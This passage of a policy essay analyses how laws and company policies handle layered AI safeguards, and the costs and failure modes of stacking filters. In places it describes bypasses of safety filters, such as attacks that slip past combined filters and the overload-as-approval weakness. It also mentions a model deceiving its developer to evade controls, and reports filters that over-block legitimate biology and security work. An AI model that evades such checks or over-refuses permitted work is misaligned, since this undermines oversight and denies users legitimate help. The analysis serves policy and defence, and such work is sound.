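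Companies may replace a default measure with another that achieves the same objective. Nuclear operators may similarly depart from the NRC's cybersecurity guide. The code probably treats misuse differently because security engineers largely agree on how to protect a network, while nobody has an equally reliable list of measures for stopping disguised requests. Even for security, the code doesn't require the measures to be independent. A single administrator's account might control the register, the encryption keys and the alarms, so an intruder who took over that account could defeat all three.

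The security duties end once the company makes the weights available to download, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download. The duty to implement appropriate safety measures has no such exemption, but what counts as appropriate depends partly on how the company releases the model. The code lists withholding the weights at first as one possible measure, so a company that can't filter or monitor downloaded copies might have to delay releasing the weights.

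Signatories must give the AI Office a full report on a model by the time they release it. A company that the office considers to be acting in good faith can submit an interim version first and the full report up to 15 working days after release. Companies don't need approval before release, so people may already be using a model when officials first examine the company's decision to rely on one filter.

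### State laws that enforce a company's own plan

California's SB 53 applies most fully to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These are mainly risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including "applying mitigations" when its assessments show a danger.

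SB 53 is stronger than a simple duty to publish because developers must also comply with the frameworks they publish. If a developer promises an input filter and an output filter in its framework, switching one off breaks the law, but the law doesn't require a second filter if the developer promised only one. The developer can also change its framework without anyone's permission. It has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, but the law sets no standard for the justification. The law's use of the plural "mitigations" would be a weak basis for claiming that a company needs two.

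A law of this kind could discourage ambitious promises, because a company that promises less has fewer ways to break the law. The American nuclear industry warned of the same effect when regulators wanted to police voluntary measures. Publishing the plans encourages stronger promises, because customers, journalists and rivals can see which company has the weakest plan. California's legislators acknowledged the law's limits, saying that they wanted more transparency and that safety would also depend on developers "taking due care".

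Officials will learn little about individual layers from SB 53's incident reports. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four types of critical incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an input filter misses a request for a weapon recipe and an output filter then blocks the recipe, nobody has to report it. Officials could learn from such near misses which layers work and which tend to fail together. The European code covers near misses better, because signatories must consider them when assessing risk and include relevant patterns in their reports on serious incidents.

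New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same four verbs as California's law but requires companies to describe their approach "in detail". Companies have 72 hours to report a critical incident. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and violations include cases where a company "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The law doesn't specify how many safeguards companies must use either. But a new office in the state's financial regulator can make rules, so New York may be able to add detail without another statute.

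Illinois Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The state's House of Representatives had passed the bill by 110 votes to none. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely similar to the California and New York laws, but with the first audit requirement of its kind in the country. The official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists mitigations among the subjects of the framework but mentions no minimum number of mitigations.

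Under the Illinois AI safety law, an independent auditor will check each year whether a large AI company complies. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes large enough to need one, if that is later. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill sets criteria for the auditor's independence, including limits on financial ties. An auditor could expose a company that promised two filters and ran only one, which is a significant improvement on trusting the company's own account. But a company that openly planned to rely on one filter could pass the same audit.

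### The federal FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as one part of a broader draft they had already released. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a safety framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", the same words California uses.

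Under the bill, large developers would have to write, follow and publish a framework and undergo a yearly audit. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) mentions no minimum number of safeguards. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for the frameworks. These could include a duty to have more than one safeguard, although the summary describes the Under Secretary's rulemaking power as "narrow".

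The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier. This requirement would cover companies with revenue above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development, both measured over three years. The verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards reach an acceptable level, which the summary defines as "adequate to ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk".

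That is a low standard for a very profitable model. Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits and has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so the benefits are 200 times as large. A second safeguard that cost $10 million and halved the risk would prevent $50 million of expected damage, five times its price, but the model would meet the standard without it. Even the cost test used to reject the nuclear vent filters compared the price of the safeguard with the harm it would prevent. A verifier could read "adequate" more strictly, but the definition doesn't require a stricter reading.

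Unlike the state laws described above, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development or use after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would last 45 days if provisional and 90 days if final. This power would be useful if all the layers were failing, but it wouldn't require developers to install them beforehand.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. Its targets include the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill doesn't clearly cover a state law requiring two safeguards, so courts might have to decide whether states could still pass one.

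### Official advice and company policies

Official advice endorses layering more openly than these laws do. The January 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report discuss defence in depth as a way to manage AI risk. The report reviews evidence for governments but doesn't recommend specific policies, so it has even less force than ordinary official advice. The American NIST framework is a recommendation. The requirements in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, bind only organisations that choose to follow it. Britain has no law on the most capable models comparable to the EU's or California's.

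California's SB 53 gives standards and industry practice a small legal role. A company's framework must describe how it incorporates them, and the company must then keep to the approach it describes. OSHA's rule for chemical plants goes much further, requiring employers to document that their equipment complies with good practice.

The most explicit commitment to layers came from a company, Anthropic. Its May 2025 policy required "defense in depth" for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, with a series of barriers to catch what earlier ones missed. The February 2026 revision separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also dropped the implied commitment to pause development, which showed how much a company can change its policy by itself.

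OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 committed the company to having safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before releasing a model with dangerous capabilities. It set no number, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 called for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before releasing a model that had reached a critical level of capability. A safety case could rest on several layers or on one very strong safeguard.

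All three companies wrote these policies themselves and can revise them, but they have also signed the European code, so they can't make a significant change quietly. The table shows what would happen if a developer with two filters wanted to drop one.

| Rule | Operative words | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy alone | The company's own | Change the policy if it promises both filters |
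| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | "write, implement, comply with" | If the framework promises both filters, publish a new version and the reasons within 30 days |
| European code | "will implement" | Find the remaining risk acceptable with a safety margin, and update its report to the AI Office |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it | Write, implement, comply with and publish | Meet the federal minimum, and satisfy a verifier if it is one of the largest developers |
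| A rule like the NRC's Part 53 | No exclusive reliance on a single safeguard | Keep a second safeguard of some kind |

Only the rule modelled on Part 53 would stop a developer from relying on a single safeguard even if it was willing to explain why. The rule would at first change little for the leading companies, which already use several safeguards, except that they could no longer cut back to one. It would matter more for a developer that had trained an equally dangerous model but relied on one filter.

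## What mandatory layers cost

Under a two-layer rule, a developer with one filter would have to build a second safeguard, run it on every request and show officials that it works. The second safeguard would also stop some harmless requests, so the rule would burden users as well as the developer.

| Cost | What it consists of | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and engineering | Running the safeguard, and paying staff to build and update it | The developer, then customers through higher prices |
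| Wrongly blocked use | Harmless requests that the safeguard stops or sends to a weaker model | Users, and the developer if they leave |
| Delay | A later release, or a withdrawal while staff fix a safeguard | Everyone who would have used the model, and the developer |
| Compliance work | Documents, audits and incident reports | The developer, and taxpayers who fund the regulator |

Dung and Mai call such costs a "safety tax" and point out that a higher tax gives developers more reason to skip safety measures. A rule that allowed only AI as weak as that of 2010 would prevent catastrophes, but it would forbid so much useful work that many developers would probably ignore it. A legal duty helps by imposing the same tax on all competitors, but a high tax also gives developers a reason to evade the law or move abroad.

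### How false alarms add up

Suppose each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests, and any one filter can veto a request. If the filters make these mistakes independently, n of them together block a share of harmless requests equal to

1 − 0.99ⁿ

Five filters block 4.9%, or about 49,000 in every million. The table compares this with the protection gained when each filter misses 10% of dangerous requests. In the last column, a shared weakness causes a fifth of each filter's misses (β = 0.2, as in the earlier example).

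| Filters | Harmless requests blocked, per million | Dangerous requests missed, if independent | Dangerous requests missed, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19,900 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 29,701 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 5 | 49,010 | 0.001% | 2.00% |

Each filter adds nearly as many false alarms as the one before, but the extra protection shrinks quickly. Suppose ten requests in every million are dangerous. With β = 0.2, the second filter blocks about 13,000 harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it stops, which might be acceptable if it stops a weapon recipe. The fifth filter blocks about 25 million for each extra dangerous one.

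Different filters can also raise false alarms on the same requests. If all five blocked the same 1% of harmless requests, such as students' questions about viruses, they would block only 10,000 per million. Requiring diverse filters is therefore likely to increase false alarms as well as protection.

Some real filters come close to the 1% in this example. The academic filter in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) wrongly flagged less than 1.5% of harmless prompts on average across seven test sets, though one version flagged 6.1% of a set of everyday instructions. Other filters do much worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, a downloadable filter from Meta, which caught 85% of violations in one test while wrongly blocking 9% of harmless cases. In a second test, on hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent, it caught only 54% and wrongly blocked 10%. Five independent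 filters with a 9% false-alarm rate would together block 38% of harmless requests.

The result also depends on which harmless prompts the testers choose. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compared public filters at settings that wrongly block 1% of harmless prompts. Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions. When the harmless ones merely looked dangerous, keeping false alarms at 1% required a setting so lenient that ShieldGemma caught only 15% to 31% of harmful prompts. Another filter, WildGuard, caught at least 97.5% in every comparison. A law that capped false alarms would therefore have to specify the test prompts as well as the percentage.

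### One joint decision instead of several vetoes

Developers can avoid many false alarms by running a careful check only on requests flagged by a screen that uses little compute. Suppose the screen flags 5% of harmless requests and misses 2% of dangerous ones. Suppose also that the careful check wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests and misses 5% of dangerous ones, and that their errors are independent.

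| Arrangement | Harmless requests blocked | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Either check can veto | 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9% | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% |
| The screen flags, then the careful check decides | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% | 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9% |

The second arrangement cuts false alarms by as much as it raises misses. It is better when harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones, the careful check is accurate, and the screen misses very little. Vetoes are better when one miss could be catastrophic, or when the layers examine different things, such as the wording of a request and the identity of the customer.

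A regulator should not count a screen followed by a careful check as two layers. The careful check never runs on the requests that the screen lets through, so it can't catch what the screen misses.

Combining the two scores can improve on both arrangements. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes such a system at Anthropic. A probe, a simple calculation on the model's internal activity, scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a separate filter. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the exchange. It can block a request that both score as moderately suspicious, even if neither score would be high enough alone, and allow one that only the probe scores as suspicious.

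Adding the probe also improved protection more than adding a second filter of the usual kind. On attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with the separate filter's scores than two separate filters' scores did with each other. Mixing model families had helped very little in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues. Basing AI checks on different evidence seems a more promising way to make them fail separately.

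### Computing has become much cheaper

According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 more refusals. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new version adds roughly 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries.

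Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs. "Serious bypasses" are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

| Design | Computing (first row = 100) | Real traffic refused | Serious bypasses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
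| One filter that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| A small filter, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| A probe, then the probe and a filter together | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The saving in computing is large and easy to measure. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears, because the older design in this comparison refused 0.073% of traffic, not 0.38%. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third, and the final design refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

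The improvement in protection is also uncertain. If the final design were no better than the first, testers would find 3.7 serious bypasses on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Still, nothing in these results suggests that the cheaper final design protects less well than the first.

Much of the saving comes from reusing calculations the model already makes. In the comparison of public filters, a separate filter took 50 to 90 milliseconds per request, while a probe that shared the model's own calculations added about 4 milliseconds. OpenAI also uses a low-compute filter to look for sensitive topics such as biology before a more compute-intensive one examines the request.

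A legal duty could accidentally forbid the design that needs the least computing. That design uses a probe, which depends on the model it protects, so a rule requiring complete separation between layers would exclude it. Officials would have to decide whether separation was worth the extra computing, preferably after testing how often the probe and the separate filter fail together.

Staff costs don't necessarily fall when computing costs do. In the month before it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Those people could no longer do their previous work, which is a loss even if it never appears as a separate expense.

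### Stronger models bring broader filters

More efficient filters don't necessarily block fewer requests, because developers widen the filters as their models become more dangerous. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that redirected most requests about biology and chemistry, and many about cybersecurity, to an older model. These filters covered far more subjects than before and intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05% of queries, since one session can contain many queries.

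The safeguards sometimes interfered with harmless questions. A journalist's question, "What is protein?", triggered the weaker model, though the same question soon received a normal answer, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards reduced Fable 5's accuracy on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18% to 55.56%.

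Passing a request to an older model can do much less damage than refusing it. On another test in the same article, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the older model completed 17.6% of those passed to it. The combined score was 22.0%, less than one point below Fable 5's own. (The comparison is rough, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.)

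By August, Anthropic had reduced biology interventions by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, it announced about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for the next version in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the second reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. This gave the filter less to block but didn't make it better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones.

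So practice seems to make a given safeguard less burdensome, but new threats add to the burden. After researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked their technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fortune (2026) quotes a similar warning from the company that users might see more false positives while it refined another set of filters.

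### Who pays for a blocked request

Biologists bore much of the burden of Fable 5's safeguards. Even after the August update, the model passed professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable one. Anthropic gives examples of why dangerous work is hard to separate from legitimate research. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. A filter that reliably stops people making weapons will therefore also stop some people developing medicines.

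According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the company charges users for some requests that its filters stop before the model answers, including biology requests. It does this to make organised attacks on the safeguards more expensive, and chose categories in which false alarms are rarest. A web page or file that the model read can also trigger a block, so users may pay for a false alarm caused by text they didn't write.

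Developers can offer exemptions, but these have drawbacks too. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes trying to fix a security flaw in a product they controlled when Claude's filters intervened. To get an exemption, the engineer would have had to wait several business days, hand over identity papers and give up protections against data storage. The post overstates its case when it argues that criminals simply use models without safeguards, because the filters still deny them the strongest model. But when a defender can't fix a flaw in time, security suffers as well as convenience.

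Monitoring reduces privacy, and as with the filters, the first version was the most burdensome. Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. It later developed a system that leaves the data in storage the customer controls, and it exempted eligible customers from retention until that system was ready.

Some of these burdens also fall on the developer. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models said its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. A mandate would reduce this competitive disadvantage by requiring rivals to have safeguards too. But it could also reduce the pressure to make filters more precise, since annoyed customers would have fewer alternatives.

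### The price of waiting

Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked and narrowed the filter afterwards, because it estimated that waiting for a better filter would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Programmers got the model sooner, while biologists had to wait. A legal duty could allow the same approach by accepting a crude, broad filter at first, provided it is reliable.

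Suppose a new model would bring its users $20 billion of benefits a year, and its release is delayed three months to finish a safeguard. Most people would keep using an older model in the meantime. If the new model is worth only a tenth more to them than the old one, the delay costs about $500 million, compared with $5 billion if they had no older model to use. If the safeguard would halve the chance of a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, waiting is worthwhile when the chance without it is above 1%, or above 10% if the delay costs the full $5 billion.

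Withdrawing a model after release can be more disruptive. On 12 June, after learning of the Amazon researchers' report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. The company later found that several weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government did lift the controls.

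The suspension resulted from a government order, not from an extra layer. A working identity check might have let Anthropic keep serving some customers. An agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is might also have shortened the interruption, and Anthropic has started to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

### Compliance work and small firms

Estimates of the paperwork's cost vary with who makes them. In 2021 the European Commission, which was proposing the AI Act, estimated that meeting its requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Checking compliance would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to about 5% to 9% of the system's value. Human oversight, the part of the Act closest to a second layer, would cost each organisation using such a system another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These figures come from listing the tasks that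 each duty would create and multiplying the hours by typical wages.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation receives money from technology companies, used the same research to predict far higher costs. It estimated €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a business with €10 million in turnover that deployed a high-risk system. Most of the €400,000 was for building a quality management system from scratch. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the original study, replied that the costs would apply only to high-risk systems, a small share of all AI, and that many companies already did some of the work.

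The CEPS researchers had the better argument about the total, but a small company without such a management system could still face costs close to the higher estimate. Both estimates cover the 2021 proposal's rules for high-risk systems, so they are a poor guide to what a second safeguard would cost the developer of a leading general-purpose model.

Compliance work favours large firms when its cost doesn't grow with the size of the business. If a framework, an audit and a reporting system cost $5 million a year, they take 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found this kind of pattern after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. Websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% and were more likely to drop small ones, so the supplier market became 17% more concentrated.

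Regulation doesn't always burden small firms most, because lawmakers often exempt them. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found that American workplaces with around 500 employees spent a larger share of their wage bills on complying with regulations than smaller or larger ones did.

The revenue thresholds in American AI laws could produce a similar pattern. California applies its full duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million, which protects start-ups but makes it expensive to grow just past the threshold. It also exempts a small company with a dangerous model. For the most severe risks, it would make more sense to base the duty on what a model can do and reduce the burden on small firms in other ways. For example, they could use filters that larger companies give away or build on a model whose developer already runs the safeguards.

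### What nuclear construction costs can show

Opponents of safety rules often point to nuclear power, which became more expensive in the United States as regulation grew. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke down five decades of American construction costs to find out why. Later plants of a given design cost more than the first ones, although builders expect costs to fall with experience. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs outside the standard reactor equipment, such as supervising workers.

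The containment building offers a more direct test because it is a safety layer. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety regulations explained only part of the rise. Low productivity also raised costs, with workers at recent plants up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected. Safety rules may have contributed to some of the supervision and slow work, so the study doesn't measure their full cost, though it does show that they weren't responsible for the whole increase.

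Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) found that reactor construction costs rose much less in many other countries and fell in South Korea. Reactors in these countries also needed several layers of protection, so layering doesn't inevitably make each new plant more expensive than the last.

AI filters have so far become cheaper, while American reactors became more expensive. A company can copy software to every data centre and improve it within weeks, but builders must pour a new containment structure for each reactor. It may be harder to reduce the cost of AI safeguards that rely on people, such as human approval and outside audits.

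Nuclear power also shows what a society can lose if safety costs keep a useful technology out of use. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. A rule that stops a nuclear plant from being built can therefore lead to deaths if people burn coal instead. Similarly, an AI safety rule could delay a medicine by keeping researchers from using the best model.

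### Setting the costs against the harm avoided

Past disasters give regulators some idea of what a layer might save. In 2016 Japan's government put the cost of the Fukushima accident at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion. For everyday AI mistakes, such as wrong refunds, a company can compare its losses before and after it adds a safeguard. Nobody can count the biological attacks that a filter prevented, so the best available method is the break-even calculation used earlier for reactor vents.

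Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year running its models and receives a billion requests a day. Each wrongly blocked request costs the user $1 in lost time or a worse answer. Suppose also that the safeguards would halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cause $100 billion in damage. The first two rows use Anthropic's published figures and count every refusal as a mistake.

| Safeguard | Extra computing | Wrongly blocked use | Worth its cost if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above |
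|---|---|---|---|
| Filters as of early 2025 (23.7% and 0.38%) | $1.2 billion | $1.4 billion | 1 in 19 |
| Filters as of early 2026 (1% and 0.05%) | $50 million | $183 million | 1 in 215 |
| Five separate vetoes, each blocking 1% | Not counted | $17.9 billion | 1 in 3 |

Within about a year, better engineering lowered the cost of this kind of protection enough to justify it against a danger less than a tenth as likely. A mandate that allowed only the 2025 design would have locked in the higher cost. A mandate for five vetoes would be very hard to justify at any plausible level of risk.

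The threshold for the 2026 filters depends heavily on how much a user loses when a request is blocked. If an older model answers instead and the user loses only 10 cents, the threshold drops to about 1 in 730. If the loss is $1, users bear nearly four-fifths of the total cost, so officials who looked only at the developer's computing bill would miss most of it.

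## How extra safeguards can make a system less safe

Besides costing money and wrongly blocking requests, an extra layer sometimes causes an accident itself or makes the people and safeguards around it less reliable. Engineers and social scientists have described several ways this can happen, and a recent experiment found one of them in teams of AI agents.

### The safety device that melted a reactor's fuel

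Charles Perrow argued that every safeguard adds a part that can affect the others in ways nobody planned. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) retells one of his examples, the October 1966 accident at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor in Michigan.

Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, traces a partial meltdown at a sodium-cooled reactor to a safety feature added late in the design. Someone had worried that if the core melted, the fuel would collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. Engineers added six metal guides to spread the molten fuel out, and covered them with thin zirconium liners to protect them from the heat. Two of the liners came loose, and the liquid sodium coolant carried them up against the core. They blocked the flow, and two fuel elements partly melted. Instruments had shown some of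 the fuel running hot since June, but workers suspected that the instruments were faulty.

Nobody was hurt. Workers later removed the guides after deciding that they had no useful safety function. Lochbaum thinks the designers could have prevented the accident by asking what would happen if a liner broke loose. Designers can similarly ask what any new safeguard could do to the rest of the system if it failed or acted at the wrong moment.

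Sometimes the answer is that a spare part adds more danger than it removes. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine fails on one flight in ten, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With n engines, the chance of losing the aircraft on a flight is

1 − 0.99ⁿ + 0.09ⁿ

The first two terms give the chance that at least one engine explodes, and the last gives the chance that all of them stop without exploding.

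| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop without exploding | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

Two engines are safest. Boeing used the same kind of reasoning, with realistic figures, when it gave the 777 two engines. In the earlier calculations with filters, an extra layer at worst added no protection, but each extra engine also brings its own chance of destroying the plane.

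A filter that can only block text is unlikely to do much damage. A monitoring agent that can edit files or close accounts is more dangerous, because an attacker who takes control of it gains those powers. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the monitor only the access it needs.

Backups also need a system to detect a failure and switch them on. Downer points out that this system must work too, and that engineers can't keep adding backups to it because each backup would need another switch. An AI system has a similar weak point in the software that sends each request to the filters and collects their verdicts. If that software treats a missing verdict as approval, an attacker who overloads both filters gets everything through. The developer can make it block the request instead, but then an overloaded filter stops the whole service.

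### Guards who rely on other guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure. An extra guard might be working for the terrorists. Guards might also try less hard because they expected their colleagues to cope, and managers who felt safer might take bigger risks.

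Disloyal guards are a real danger. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

Sagan called the loss of effort "social shirking". Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces a passage in which he explains that engineers tend to overlook it because backup pumps, unlike guards, aren't aware of each other. To illustrate the effect, he supposed that a lone guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

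Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that there was no public data on the size of this effect, and showed how much the result depends on that size. The table gives the chance that at least one guard is effective under Sagan's assumption and under two of Bunn's.

| Guards | Each new guard subtracts 15 points | Each new guard lowers effectiveness by 15% of its current value | The same, by 5% |
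|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard does slight harm and six guards are useless, but under Bunn's mildest assumption, six guards are almost perfect. Bunn added that larger forces can require two people for every critical task, so one traitor can't act alone, and that their guards are more likely to expect to win and therefore to fight.

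In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, disloyalty and shirking. But a simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions. Bunn suggested comparing how guard forces of different sizes perform in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage. Even these tests would probably understate shirking, because guards know when they are being tested and pay attention.

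### Bigger risks behind a backup

Sagan's main example of people taking bigger risks is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The joint that leaked had two seals in case one failed, but the cold stiffened both. The night before the launch, engineers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned about the cold, and four senior managers at first supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second seal.

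Other investigators explain the decision differently. The official commission emphasised pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed procedures through which NASA had gradually come to accept dangerous flights. These accounts can all be partly true, but the managers' recollections give some support to Sagan's. One said they had asked what would happen if the first seal failed, and "the answer was, the secondary O-ring would seat".

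The better a new layer is, the more careless people have to become to cancel its benefit. Suppose a developer's filter misses 1% of dangerous requests, and the developer adds an independent second filter that misses 10% of what reaches it. Together they miss 0.1%. The first filter's staff would have to let its miss rate rise to 10% before the system again missed 1% of dangerous requests. If the second filter misses 80%, the first filter's miss rate only has to rise to 1.25%. Weak layers are therefore the most likely to backfire, since they may reassure people as much as strong ones do.

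### Layers that fail silently

When one layer of protection stops working, the others hide the failure, and the system seems to run normally. In *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen called this the "fallacy" of defence in depth. He observed that people who work behind several layers often don't notice their mistakes right away, unlike a driver in heavy traffic, who notices most mistakes at once and corrects them.

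Commercial pressure makes the problem worse. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) argued that people constantly look for ways to save money and effort, and that skipping a safety check has no visible effect while the other layers hold. The layers therefore tend to weaken together. He analysed the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987, and found that managers in several departments had each made decisions to save time or money without seeing how the others had reduced the ship's safety. He thought that by then, if one mistake had not caused an accident, another would have.

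Rasmussen expected finding hidden faults quickly to help more than making them rarer. Suppose two filters each break once a year, independently and without any sign. If staff take six months to notice, each filter is out of action about half the time, and both are out together for about three months a year. If staff find each fault within a day, both filters are broken on the same day only about once in 365 years. If faults still took six months to notice, each filter would have to break far less than once a year to achieve the same result.

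Staff must test the filters separately to get this benefit. If they send a dangerous request through the whole system and the second filter blocks it, they don't learn whether the first is still working. They also need to test all the layers together.

Rasmussen also wanted safety margins to be visible to the people who make daily decisions. A successful safety department has no visible results, so managers under pressure cut it first. An AI company could give its managers a daily count of the dangerous requests, including test requests, that each layer caught or missed, so that they would notice a layer weakening before an attacker did.

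### Slices of cheese

The best-known picture of layered safety comes from James Reason, a British psychologist. In his model, each safeguard is a slice of Swiss cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model* gives the example of surgeons operating on the wrong part of the body. The safeguards include a convention for marking left and right on X-rays, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct place on the patient's skin, and a later check of that mark against the records.

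*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) says Reason drew the first version of the Swiss cheese model on a napkin in a pub in 1987 with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer. Some holes in its layers are mistakes by people on the spot. Others are "latent conditions", such as poor training or neglected maintenance, which managers may have created years before.

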